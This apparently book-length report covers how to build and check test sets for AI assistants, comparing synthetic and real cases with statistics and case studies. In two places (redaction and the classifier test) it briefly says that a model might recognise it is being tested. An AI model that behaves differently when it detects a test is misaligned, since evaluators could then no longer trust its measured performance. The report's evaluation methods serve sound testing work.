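Once the labels are ready, someone outside the development team should hold the sample, run the tests, log every run and return only overall scores. Developers who can read individual failures will fix them, often without improving much else.

Even overall scores leak information if developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose they write 20 prompts that all have a true success rate of 72% and score each on the same 200 cases. If the chance errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 78% on average. Because the prompts share cases, their errors partly coincide and the inflation would be smaller, but the best prompt's score would still be too high. The shop should choose among the prompts on development data and run only the chosen one on the sealed sample.

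A sample also goes out of date as products, policies and customers change. The shop could draw a new one every quarter and run the current assistant on both the old and the new sample. If the assistant scores 80% on the old sample and 72% on the new one, either developers have tuned it to the old cases or customers' requests have become harder. If the score of an early version that nobody tuned to the old sample drops by as much, harder requests are probably the cause. The shop can then give the old cases to the developers to study failures.

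### How many cases

For a success rate p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a failure never occurs in the sample, this formula gives a misleading margin of zero. A better method is to find the failure rate u at which a sample of n cases would have only a 5% chance of containing no such failure, so that (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, u is close to 3/n.

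| Cases | Margin around 72% success | Upper 95% bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.8 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | ±6.2 points | 1.5% |
| 300 | ±5.1 points | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | ±1.1 points | 0.05% |

Two hundred cases are enough to show that a synthetic score of 91.5% is almost 20 points too high, but they give much less precise estimates for each kind of request. With the shop's real mix of requests, about 50 of the 200 would raise several issues, and a 50% success rate on those 50 would have a margin of error of nearly 14 points either way.

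Rare failures take the most cases to rule out. The double refund happens once in 2,000 real requests, and the shop would need about 6,000 cases without one to rule out a failure that frequent. If the shop has reason to think that only requests with several issues trigger it, about 1,500 such requests without a double refund would be enough, because the rate among them is one in 500.

All these figures are correct only if the cases are independent. If each customer contributes m messages, and the results on one customer's messages have a correlation of ρ, the sample is only as precise as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases. With five messages per customer and a correlation of 0.3, a thousand messages are as precise as about 455 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.8 points to 4.1.

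When the shop compares two versions, it should run both on the same cases. Suppose the new version succeeds where the old one fails on 8% of all cases, and fails where the old one succeeds on 5%. The new version is then 3 points better, with a margin of error of 2.2 points on a thousand shared cases. If each version had its own thousand cases, the margin would be about 3.9 points, too wide to show that the new version is better. With 200 shared cases, the margin would be 5.0 points.

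Hand-labelling several thousand cases is expensive, and a shop can sometimes narrow its margins by adding machine-graded cases and correcting for the grader's errors.

### Before launch

A new product has no deployment data, so its developers have to borrow the nearest real cases they can get.

| Source | What may differ after launch | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a small group | Volunteers may be more patient or more skilled than other users | Invite a random group and record who declines |
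| Logs of the previous system | People write differently to a form or an employee than to an assistant | Compare message length and missing details with the pilot |
| Comparable sites | Customers, policies and records vary from place to place | Report each site separately |

A pilot comes closest to real use because customers respond to the new assistant. An employee can approve each refund before it goes through to limit the harm from mistakes. The predecessor's logs offer many more cases, cover the whole year, and are good evidence of what people ask for and how often, but they don't show how customers would have answered the new assistant's questions.

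Testing at several comparable sites shows how much performance varies between them. Results from one site can be badly misleading, as the uneven results of Epic's first sepsis model showed. FDA considers a single site generally insufficient and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Even three sites are few for estimating performance at a fourth. For general-purpose assistants, public collections of chatbot conversations such as WildChat can substitute for deployment data, but they contain few requests to any particular shop.

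Unlabelled inputs are often available before labelled ones, and they help estimate how often each kind of input occurs. Kulynych and colleagues describe work by Ktena and others in which unlabelled medical images from the setting where the model would be used helped a generator produce useful training examples. But the developers still needed labelled cases from that setting to confirm that the model had improved. For the same reason, the shop should treat any score from borrowed cases as provisional and draw a proper sample in the first weeks after launch.

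### Consent and redaction

Customers' messages contain names, addresses and sometimes health details, so a shop needs a lawful basis and a clear explanation to customers before it uses them for testing. If it asks for consent, the customers who agree may differ from those who refuse. For instance, someone disputing a large refund may be less willing to share the conversation. Where the law allows, the shop can compare summary figures for the two groups, such as the share of each kind of request, without reading messages from customers who refused.

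Removing personal details protects customers but can change the task. If a program deletes order numbers, requests that were complete become incomplete. If it replaces each name with a bracketed label, every message looks like part of a test, which may affect a model that recognises tests. Changing dates can change the correct answer, because a purchase made 20 days ago may appear to have been made 40 days ago.

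Consistent substitutes avoid much of this. The shop can replace an order number with the same invented one in the message and the database. It can also move all the dates in a case by the same number of weeks, which preserves the intervals and the days of the week but not the season. Some details are harder to replace. A customer who mentions being the only vet on a small island is identifiable without a name, but removing the remark makes the message more ordinary.

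A few authorised employees can measure the effect of redaction by running the assistant on the original and redacted versions of perhaps a hundred cases in a secure system. If the results differ often, the redacted sample isn't a good substitute for the originals. The shop may then be better off keeping the originals in the secure system and testing each new version of the assistant there.

Generating a synthetic copy of the archive doesn't remove the privacy problem. Kulynych and colleagues explain that if a dataset is guaranteed to give accurate answers to too many questions about the original, an attacker can reconstruct individual records from it, even if every row is invented. Formal privacy methods limit this risk by making some answers less accurate. When people need valid answers to questions they can't list in advance, the paper recommends secure computing environments or controlled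 access to the real data.

### EDIT-Bench

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *EDIT-Bench* how much work it takes to turn real use into a finished test. They built a free extension for a popular code editor. A programmer highlights some code, types an instruction, and chooses between edits from two models. The extension records the instruction, the file, the highlighted section and the cursor position. Users were not paid but got free access to the models, and an ethics board approved the study. The extension collected code for research by default, but users could opt out, and the instructions advised anyone working on sensitive code to do so. Confidential commercial code is therefore probably underrepresented.

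The users' instructions are much less tidy than those annotators write for tests. Some users pasted only an error message, and one typed just "remove", which makes sense only with the rest of the file. Most models failed the same half of the problems, approximately, and the instructions for those problems were roughly a fifth as long as the others.

Chi and colleagues then reduced and expanded the collection in several steps.

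| Step | Cases left | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep edits that a user accepted | 2,672 | Easier, because requests on which both models failed drop out |
| Keep Python and JavaScript | Just over 1,700 | Unclear |
| Remove near-copies and trivial or purely stylistic requests | About 470 | Harder |
| Keep requests that are clear enough and possible to test | 109 | Probably clearer than in use |
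| Translate into the other languages in the set | 540 | Gives five languages equal weight, though most users write in English |

Five experienced programmers wrote the tests for EDIT-Bench and screened for personal information, and a second team member reviewed each case. This makes the individual problems more reliable, but because the problems were selected, a score on them doesn't estimate success on programmers' requests in general. In this report's terms, EDIT-Bench is idealised data from a real source, with machine translations added.

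Translation also makes the benchmark look larger than it is. The best of the 40 models, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 64.8% of the 540 problems. If the problems were independent, the margin of error would be 4.0 points. If a model always solved all five versions of a problem or none, the sample would be equivalent to only about 109 independent cases, and the margin would be 9.0 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. Later descriptions can omit the translation, as *SAFEdit* (2026) does when it describes the benchmark as 540 real-world problems.

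Across 17 models, scores on EDIT-Bench correlated at only 0.24 with scores on Aider Polyglot, a test built from coding exercises. This could mean that exercises rank models poorly for everyday editing, but the two tests also differ in format and programming languages, and with so few models the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.65.

### What the law asks of test data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. A sensible reading is that wrong labels count as errors but customers' spelling mistakes do not, because they help make the sample representative.

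These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amended Act, gives 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 as the date for the uses listed in Annex III. The list includes certain systems for recruitment, credit and education. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery.

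The amendments also affect tests for bias, which may need data on ethnicity or health. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, a new Article 4a permits the use of such sensitive data where it is strictly necessary to address bias and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough.

In non-binding draft guidance, the US FDA asks manufacturers to show that test data represent the intended patients, to report results for subgroups, and to explain how they generated any synthetic data and why those data suit the purpose. The draft has no date of application, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finalise it in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

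## Checking a synthetic test set against real cases

A shop with real cases can check its synthetic test set in two ways. It can compare the messages in the two sets, which takes little work and shows where the generator went wrong. It can also run the same assistants on both sets and compare their scores. If the two checks disagree, the shop should rely on the scores, because messages can differ in ways that don't affect an assistant, and sets that look alike can still produce different scores.

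Comparing messages doesn't require correct answers, so the shop can use unlabelled messages from its development archive and save its held-out real sample for comparing results.

### Simple counts

The shop should start with features that are easy to count. Suppose it finds the following:

| Feature | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 46 words | 17 words |
| No order number | 12% | 31% |
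| Several issues at once | 5% | 25% |
| Photo attached | 0% | 18% |

The last row shows the most serious difference. Reweighting can correct for too few messages with several issues, but it can't produce a result for photos if the test contains none. Differences in length are common. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), a study of generated tests for search engines, also reports that real queries are shorter than synthetic ones.

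In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) made similar counts for pictures from drones (unmanned aerial vehicles, or UAVs). They compared 446 generated pictures with 194 real ones from the same five kinds of scene, including illegal parking and water rescue. Pedestrians appeared in 81.25% of the real illegal-parking pictures but in none of the generated ones. Small objects were also too rare. In three of the five kinds of scene, only 0.35% to 1.05% of the generated objects were as small as the smallest quarter of real objects in the same kind of scene. Small objects are usually harder to detect, so counting them can reveal a problem before anyone runs a detector.

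### A classifier that tells synthetic from real

Counts reveal only the differences that someone thought to look for. A classifier can find others. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Take equally many cases from both sets and label each one "synthetic" or "real".
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
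3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what chance would give.

Suppose the shop takes 1,000 messages from each set, trains a classifier on 1,600 of the 2,000 to tell the sets apart, and tests it on the other 400. If both sets had the same distribution, accuracy would be around 50%, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4 × 400)) = 2.5 points, and would exceed 54% only about one time in twenty. The shop's classifier gets 88%, so the sets clearly differ.

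To find out how the classifier tells generated messages from real ones, the shop reads the messages it sorted most confidently. Many of the generated ones begin with a polite greeting. When the shop deletes greetings and sign-offs from both sets and retrains the classifier, accuracy falls from 88% to 80%. When it also keeps only messages that contain an order number, accuracy falls to 68%. Greetings probably don't affect whether the assistant pays the right refund, but a missing order number might. The original 88% reflects both, so it doesn't measure how much of the difference matters. It does suggest that the assistant could use the same clues to recognise a test.

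The synthetic and real sets should contribute equal numbers of messages, because otherwise a classifier could score well by always naming the larger set. As in any split, all messages from one customer should go into the same part.

An accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the sets are the same. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the formula given by Lopez-Paz and Oquab implies that a test on 100 messages has only about a 26% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 94% for 1,000 messages. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) also warns against using this method on small datasets, because some cases have to be set aside for training. With few cases, the shop can at least replace the approximate formula for the accuracies expected by chance with a *permutation test*, which shuffles the "synthetic" and "real" labels many times, repeats the analysis each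 time, and checks how often the shuffled labels give an accuracy at least as high as the original one.

### Distances between embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To measure how far apart two sets are, the shop can embed every message and calculate three averages: the similarity between pairs of synthetic messages, between pairs of real messages, and between a synthetic message and a real one. A common measure, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), combines them:

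MMD² = (synthetic with synthetic) + (real with real) − 2 × (synthetic with real)

If the averages are 0.62, 0.41 and 0.44, the result is 0.62 + 0.41 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.15. This number means little by itself, so the shop should compare it with the result for two random halves of the real messages, which should be close to zero.

A large distance doesn't independently confirm the classifier's result. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) shows that a classifier test is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular measure of similarity. The classifier learns which differences to measure, while a ready-made embedding fixes them in advance.

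In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that developers use to test whether models refuse, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and by embeddings.

| Texts compared | By shared words | By embeddings |
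|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were therefore more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary user queries. Part of that gap may arise because user queries cover many subjects, but MMD and a second measure of distance between sets also showed a difference between the benchmarks and the queries. By these measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020).

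The benchmarks may still be realistic tests of attacks. Kaur points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, while real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, some of them in code or in other languages. A set of harmful requests could differ greatly from ordinary queries but closely resemble what attackers send, as its makers intend. To check that, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

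### Why a distance can't predict the score

Even measuring a test set's distance from the right kind of traffic can't show how much a score will change, or in which direction. Suppose 30% of the shop's real messages are photos without text, and the synthetic test has none of these but otherwise matches real use perfectly. Three assistants each score 90% on the test.

| Assistant | Success on photo messages | Score in real use | Change |
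|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 72% | −18 points |
| B | 90% | 90% | None |
| C | 100% | 93% | +3 points |

The distance between the two sets is the same in every row, because it depends only on the messages.

A well-known theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, does connect distance with error. It applies to systems that make a two-way decision, such as whether to pay or refuse a refund. Let ε_syn(h) and ε_real(h) be the error rates of a system h on synthetic and real cases. Then

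ε_real(h) ≤ ε_syn(h) + ½·d(synthetic, real) + λ

A system's error in real use is at most its error on the synthetic test, plus half of a distance d, plus a term λ (lambda). The distance, usually written d_HΔH, depends on a family H of possible systems. Any two systems in H disagree with each other on some fraction of synthetic cases and some fraction of real ones. Half of d is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair in H. λ is the lowest total error, synthetic plus real, that a single system in H can achieve.

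The proof compares h with that best joint system, h*. On real cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on real cases is at most ½·d higher than on synthetic ones. On synthetic cases, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½·d gives the bound.

For the three assistants, ½·d is 30 points, because two systems could disagree on every photo message and agree on everything else. If some system could handle all the messages correctly, λ would be zero, and the real error would be at most 10% + 30% = 40%. The actual errors of 28%, 10% and 7% are all within this limit. Swapping the two sets in the formula gives a lower limit of 10% − 30%, which is below zero, so the bound allows any real error from 0% to 40%, including errors lower than on the synthetic test.

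The bound becomes useless when the distance is large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that estimating d essentially means finding the best classifier for telling the two sets apart. The shop's classifier does this with 88% accuracy, so ½·d is at least 2 × 0.88 − 1 = 0.76 if H is flexible enough to make the same distinction. Adding the synthetic error of 8.5% gives a bound of at least 84.5%.

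A small distance isn't enough either, because λ depends on the correct answers. Suppose the messages in both sets are identical, but a policy change has reversed the correct decision for 20% of them. The distance is zero, but any system that sees only the messages must get each of those 20% wrong in one set or the other, so λ is at least 20%. Comparing unlabelled messages cannot detect this labelling shift.

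Experiments also show that similar inputs can give different results. In *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026), researchers generated queries like those of people trying to find something they only vaguely remember. The embeddings of the generated and original queries correlated at more than 0.93, and most search results were comparable. But search that matches texts by their embeddings found significantly more of the relevant pages in its first 1,000 results with the original queries. Conversely, a simulator with a low User-Sim Index can still give a fairly accurate success rate, as the simulated customers on τ-bench showed.

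### Running the same systems on both sets

To compare results directly, the shop should choose several assistants, keep their prompts and settings fixed, and run each one on both sets with the same grading rules. If it has only one serious candidate, it can include earlier versions and cheaper models. It should then compare the scores, how the assistants rank, and the kinds of errors they make.

To check the score levels, the shop needs each assistant's change in score, with a margin of error. A fall from 91.5% on 1,000 synthetic messages to 72% on 200 real ones is 19.5 points, give or take about 6.4. The shop can roughly correct a similar assistant's synthetic score if every assistant falls by about the same amount, but not if the falls vary widely.

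For the order, a common measure is *Kendall's tau*. Look at every pair of systems, count the pairs that both tests put in the same order and those they put in opposite orders, and calculate

τ = (same − opposite) / (number of pairs)

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 when the two rankings match completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *Spearman's correlation*, also common, has the same range but uses the distance between each system's two ranks. *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (2018) proposes reporting the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order. With no ties, this share is (τ + 1)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means 90% of pairs are in the same order.

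All these measures depend on which systems are compared. According to the 2018 paper, including several versions of one method can distort the result. If the shop includes five nearly identical assistants that the synthetic test overrates, the same mistake counts five times for every rival they wrongly beat. With few systems, agreement may also be luck, since a random ordering of four systems has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the real order.

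### Road debris in drone pictures

Zhi and colleagues used this approach to test whether generated pictures could help choose a system for drones. In one experiment, the systems had to find debris on roads. The real test had 76 pictures with 417 pieces of debris, and the synthetic test had 200 pictures with 1,101 pieces, so both averaged about 5.5 pieces per picture.

To make the synthetic pictures, the researchers took frames from real drone videos and had an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, add debris in specified places. A model rejected blurred or implausible results, and a person reviewed the rest. An annotator drew a box around each piece of debris, and someone else checked the boxes.

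Four systems that accept written instructions then searched both sets. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped enough with the annotator's. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity.

| System | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False alarms per picture, real | False alarms per picture, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
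| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

Every system scored lower on the synthetic pictures, but the ranking stayed the same. To see how much of this could be chance, the researchers used a *bootstrap*. They drew pictures at random from a set, allowing repeats, until they had as many as the set contained, and recalculated every system's F1 on that sample. They did this 10,000 times for each set. The middle 95% of the differences in F1 between two systems gave an interval for one system's lead over the other.

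They then put each pair of systems into one of three categories:

- *preserved*, if both intervals exclude zero and favour the same system
- *reversed*, if both intervals exclude zero but favour different systems
- *unresolved*, if either interval includes zero

Of the six pairs of systems, three kept their order, none reversed and three were unresolved. The three that kept their order were Gemini's leads over each of the other systems. Gemini also came first in all 10,000 selections from both sets, which is strong evidence for choosing it. The lack of reversals is only weak evidence about the order of the other three systems. For example, Qwen led LocateAnything by only 0.024 on the real pictures, and with just 76 pictures that difference could easily be chance.

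The researchers also checked whether the synthetic set's larger size mattered by repeatedly picking 76 of its 200 pictures at random. Gemini came first every time, but the full ranking matched the ranking on real pictures in only 71.44% of the selections. Both analyses treat pictures as independent. If several came from the same flight, the bootstrap intervals would be too narrow.

The synthetic test identified the right system, but the systems failed in different ways on the two sets. On the real pictures, Rex-Omni missed about 3.2 pieces of debris per picture and raised 1.9 false alarms. On the synthetic ones, it missed about 3.1 but raised 10.2 false alarms. Developers relying on the synthetic results would mostly work on false alarms, although missed debris is the more common error on real pictures.

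### Traffic in drone pictures

Zhi and colleagues got a different result when they tested four detectors on eight kinds of traffic object, such as cars, bicycles and pedestrians. The real test set was 1,610 pictures from VisDrone, a public benchmark. The synthetic test set was the 446 generated pictures described above, which came from a different generator. The scores are *average precision* (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and places boxes more accurately.

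| Detector | AP, real | AP, synthetic | Rank, real | Rank, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | 1 | 4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | 2 | 1 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | 3 | 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | 4 | 3 |

This time every detector scored higher on the synthetic pictures. The gains ranged from 5.9 points for Faster R-CNN to 20.0 for RF-DETR, so no single correction would turn the synthetic scores into real ones. Faster R-CNN dropped from first on the real pictures to last on the synthetic ones. That reversed the order of three of the six pairs of detectors, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is zero.

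This experiment has no bootstrap intervals, so its pairs can't strictly be classed as preserved, reversed or unresolved. The real scores span only 2.2 points, so some of the apparent reversals may be chance. Some may also depend on how the researchers scored the boxes. RF-DETR comes second on the real pictures, but last if a box has to overlap an object very closely to count.

The exaggerated lead is harder to dismiss. RF-DETR beat Faster R-CNN by 12.75 points on the synthetic pictures but trailed it by 1.32 points on the real ones. A buyer who relied on the synthetic test might pay much more for RF-DETR and see no benefit.

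It isn't clear that the generator caused the change in ranking. The synthetic pictures show scenes such as fires and illegal fishing, while VisDrone has its own mix of scenes, so the two sets would differ even if all the pictures were real. The researchers also had real pictures of the scenes in the synthetic set, but they used them only for the counts, not to test the detectors. They acknowledge that the counts don't show why the ranking changed. A fairer test of the generator would run the detectors on generated and real pictures of the same scenes.

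The debris and traffic experiments also used different tasks, systems and generators. They show that choosing a system by its results on a synthetic test can work in one case and fail in another, but they don't show which difference between the cases was responsible.

### When the order survives

A theorem helps explain why two systems can keep the same ranking when their scores change. Shoshan, Bhonker and colleagues (2021) prove in *Synthetic Data for Model Selection* that the difference in error between two systems depends only on cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose again that a new version of the refund assistant leads by three points, because it alone succeeds on 8% of synthetic messages and the old version alone succeeds on 5%. The other 87% affect both scores equally, so they can be too easy without changing the lead. But if messages like those in the 5% are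 twice as common in real use, and messages like those in the 8% are no more common, the old version leads by two points.

The lead can therefore change by no more than the sum of the differences in frequency between the two sets, counting only cases on which the systems disagree. If the synthetic lead is larger than that sum, the order must be the same in real use, provided that the correct answers are the same. For most language tests, this guarantee is too weak to use. In the refund test, the share of complete requests is 40 points too high, while the shares of incomplete requests and requests with several issues are each 20 points too low. These differences add up to 80 points, so if the assistants could disagree on any of the requests, only a lead of more than 80 points would guarantee the same order.

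In practice, synthetic data often rank models in the same order as real data even when the two differ by much more than the theorem allows, but this depends heavily on the generator. Shoshan and colleagues tested 170 image classifiers on small images from four generators. Two generators ranked the classifiers in almost the same order as real images did, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 and 0.98. The correlations for the other two were −0.19 and 0.14. The estimated distance from the real images was 3.5% and 8.7% for the first two generators, and 43% and 34% for the other two, so in this test a large distance was a useful warning that the ranking was unreliable.

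The researchers also ranked 390 classifiers on ImageNet. Rankings on images from a newer generator, DiT, had correlations between 0.79 and 0.91 with the ranking on real photographs. The correlation fell as they raised a setting called guidance, which makes generated pictures more typical of their class and less varied. Rankings on the real photographs from Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet had correlations of at least 0.994.

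With an older generator, BigGAN, the correlation was −0.363. The researchers gave each BigGAN picture a weight, chosen so that the weighted errors of 50 other classifiers matched their known errors on real photographs. This raised the correlation for the 390 classifiers to 0.978, and using only five classifiers with known errors raised it to 0.931. The pictures were incoherent, so a test doesn't have to look realistic to rank systems well. But this method needs labelled real cases to calculate the known errors.

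These generators were trained on the same collections of real photographs that the synthetic tests were meant to imitate. A language model that writes refund requests from a short prompt may not have been trained on any of the shop's messages, so a ranking based on those requests could easily be less reliable.

The kind of system being tested can matter too. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) compares prediction models trained and tested on generated tables. The comparison favoured complex models that could copy the generator's patterns, including its mistakes, and more synthetic data made this worse. The models that benefited most were neural networks, like the generator.

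A generation method can also work for one dataset and fail for another. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) reports the losses (average errors) of several classifiers on real data and on ordinary synthetic data. For eight classifiers on a dataset called CREDIT, 25 of the 28 pairs ranked in the same order on real and synthetic data. For five classifiers on a dataset called BANK, only three of the ten pairs did, and the classifier that was best on real data came last on synthetic data. However, the real losses on BANK ranged only from 0.094 to 0.117. The classifier that was best on synthetic data had a real loss of 0.105, so choosing it would have given only slightly worse results than choosing the best one.

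It also matters which quantity researchers rank. Developers often test image classifiers on photographs with artificial noise, blur or fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 classifiers to see whether those that handled these changes well also handled new, unaltered photographs well.

To separate robustness from general accuracy, they first used standard classifiers to estimate the accuracy on new photographs to expect from a given accuracy on the original test. A classifier's *effective robustness* is how far its accuracy on the new photographs exceeds that expectation. If a classifier scores 76% on them and standard classifiers with the same original test accuracy score 74%, its effective robustness is two points.

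Effective robustness to artificial changes barely predicted effective robustness on the new photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for changes such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for small alterations designed to fool a classifier. But accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on the new photographs almost perfectly, so the original test could still rank classifiers by accuracy. Adding random typing errors to generated refund requests may also fail to show which assistant copes best with real customers. The classifiers are now old, but later results from Shoshan and colleagues also suggest that the kind of synthetic data makes a large difference.

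More recent studies of search engines report good agreement, though on an easier question. In *STCALIR* (2026), a test of searches in Algerian legal texts, partly machine-made relevance labels put 11 systems in much the same order as human labels did, with a tau between 0.82 and 0.89. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Portuguese-language test of 15 systems, language models' labels gave a tau between 0.79 and 0.87 on one measure, so about seven to eleven of the 105 pairs of systems changed order. Using one human annotator's labels also moved the third-best system to ninth, so human labels can change the ranking too.

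Both comparisons replaced only the labels, so they don't show that generated queries would give the right order. *GenTREC* (2025) cites work by Rahmani and others that generated both queries and labels and got results comparable to a traditional test's. Agreement on individual labels isn't a reliable guide to whether the ranking is right. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) reports that closer agreement with human labels didn't necessarily improve the ranking, and low agreement didn't necessarily make it worse.

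There is less evidence for tests in simulators. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which simulated scenes reproduced many of the trends seen in real tests. But it notes that researchers have studied synthetic data much less for testing than for training, and that any conclusion depends on how faithful the simulation is.

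### Is a correct ranking enough?

Test builders often defend synthetic tests by arguing that a test only has to rank systems in the right order. *STCALIR* and *NormasTCU* both make this argument for search engines. It is reasonable when someone has already decided to use one of several systems and only has to choose which. The debris test would have worked well for a buyer in that position, even though its scores were too low.

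A shop usually has to make other decisions. It needs the actual success rate to decide whether to launch the assistant at all, or how many staff to keep for the requests it fails. If even the best candidate succeeds on only 60% of real requests, a perfect ranking won't show that. To decide whether a better assistant is worth a higher price, the shop needs the size of the lead, which the traffic test got badly wrong. And to decide what to fix, it needs to know which errors are common in real use.

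Even for choosing a system, a high rank correlation can mislead. Suppose a synthetic test ranks ten systems correctly except that it reverses the top three. Only three of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order, so tau is 0.87, about as high as in the search studies. Yet the third-best system comes out first. The correlation is high because the test separates good systems from poor ones, but a buyer usually has to choose among the good ones.

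The *regret* from such a mistake is the real performance of the best system minus that of the system the synthetic test picked. In the traffic experiment, the regret was 20.45 − 19.13 = 1.32 points, although the order was badly wrong. *Synthics* (2026) describes a similar case in which many of the best configurations performed almost equally well, so choosing even the tenth best lost little performance. Regret can be large even when only one pair is in the wrong order, if that pair includes the best system and that system is much better than the next.

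The shop still needs a real sample if it relies only on the ranking, because it can't calculate regret or tau without real results. But relying only on the ranking can reduce the number of real cases needed, because the shop can compare assistants on the same messages. If the sample doesn't show which of the top two assistants is better, the shop can collect more cases on which they disagree, or choose the cheaper one if the interval rules out a difference large enough to matter. It should check the ranking again when a candidate works in a new way, such as reading photos when earlier assistants could read only text.

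## Building realistic test fixtures

If a comparison with real cases shows that the synthetic test is too easy, the shop can rebuild it. Programmers call everything they set up before a test its *fixture*. To test a function that adds up a customer's refunds, a programmer might put three known refunds in a small database, run the function and check the total. Because the database is the same every time, a different total points to a change in the code. An AI assistant's fixture contains the messages, files, databases and simulated users it will work with. Three tidy refunds are enough to check addition, but they don't test how the assistant handles the shop's untidy records.

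### What synthetic cases do better than real ones

Synthetic cases are useful even to a shop with plenty of real ones, because it can change one feature of a synthetic case and leave the rest alone. Customers who omit their order number may also write less clearly, so a lower success rate on their archived messages doesn't show how much the missing number matters. The shop can find out by running the same synthetic requests with and without the number.

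A builder can also produce rare cases on demand. Suppose the shop suspects that the assistant pays some refunds twice because the payment system times out and the assistant tries again. In the payment log, a time-out occurs in one of every 250 requests that raise several issues, so the shop would need about 25,000 of these requests to see 100 time-outs. Instead, the shop can plant a time-out in each of 100 synthetic requests of this kind. If the assistant pays twice in 50 of them, the expected rate in real use is 1/250 × 1/2, or one double payment in every 500 requests that raise several issues. This assumes that planted time-outs have the same effect as real ones and that nothing else causes double payments.

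Some cases are too dangerous to try on live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents vague instructions about the servers and other infrastructure that software runs on, where a wrong guess could take down a working service. Simulated cases can also come with known answers. Liu and David describe a driving simulator that produced pictures of rare street objects, such as fire hydrants, and labelled them automatically. Using invented customers also protects the privacy of real ones, provided the builder doesn't copy details from the archive.

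New cases also help when models may have memorised the old ones. SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks for coding agents, uses problems that programmers reported on GitHub and checks each solution with hidden automatic tests. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) recounts that OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and later recommended SWE-bench Pro, partly because test material from Verified had got into models' training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), as one step of its method, uses one language model to reword each problem and another to check that no requirement has gone missing. Rewording makes a problem harder to recognise, but a model may still remember the fix, so newly invented tasks give better protection.

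### Measuring what is untidy in real cases

The shop should start with messages and records from its development archive and leave the held-out sample sealed. Staff read a few hundred cases, list every irregularity that a tidy test would lack, and count how often each occurs.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) did this for programming requests. They took the first request from each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and kept the 718 that set a programming task. GPT-5.4 then sorted the contents of each request into categories. For a bug fix, these were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the problem, details of the user's computer and software, and anything else.

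About 88% of the real requests contained only a description of the problem or new feature, sometimes with a few miscellaneous details, compared with 7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. The real requests were also more casual: 87% were written casually, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

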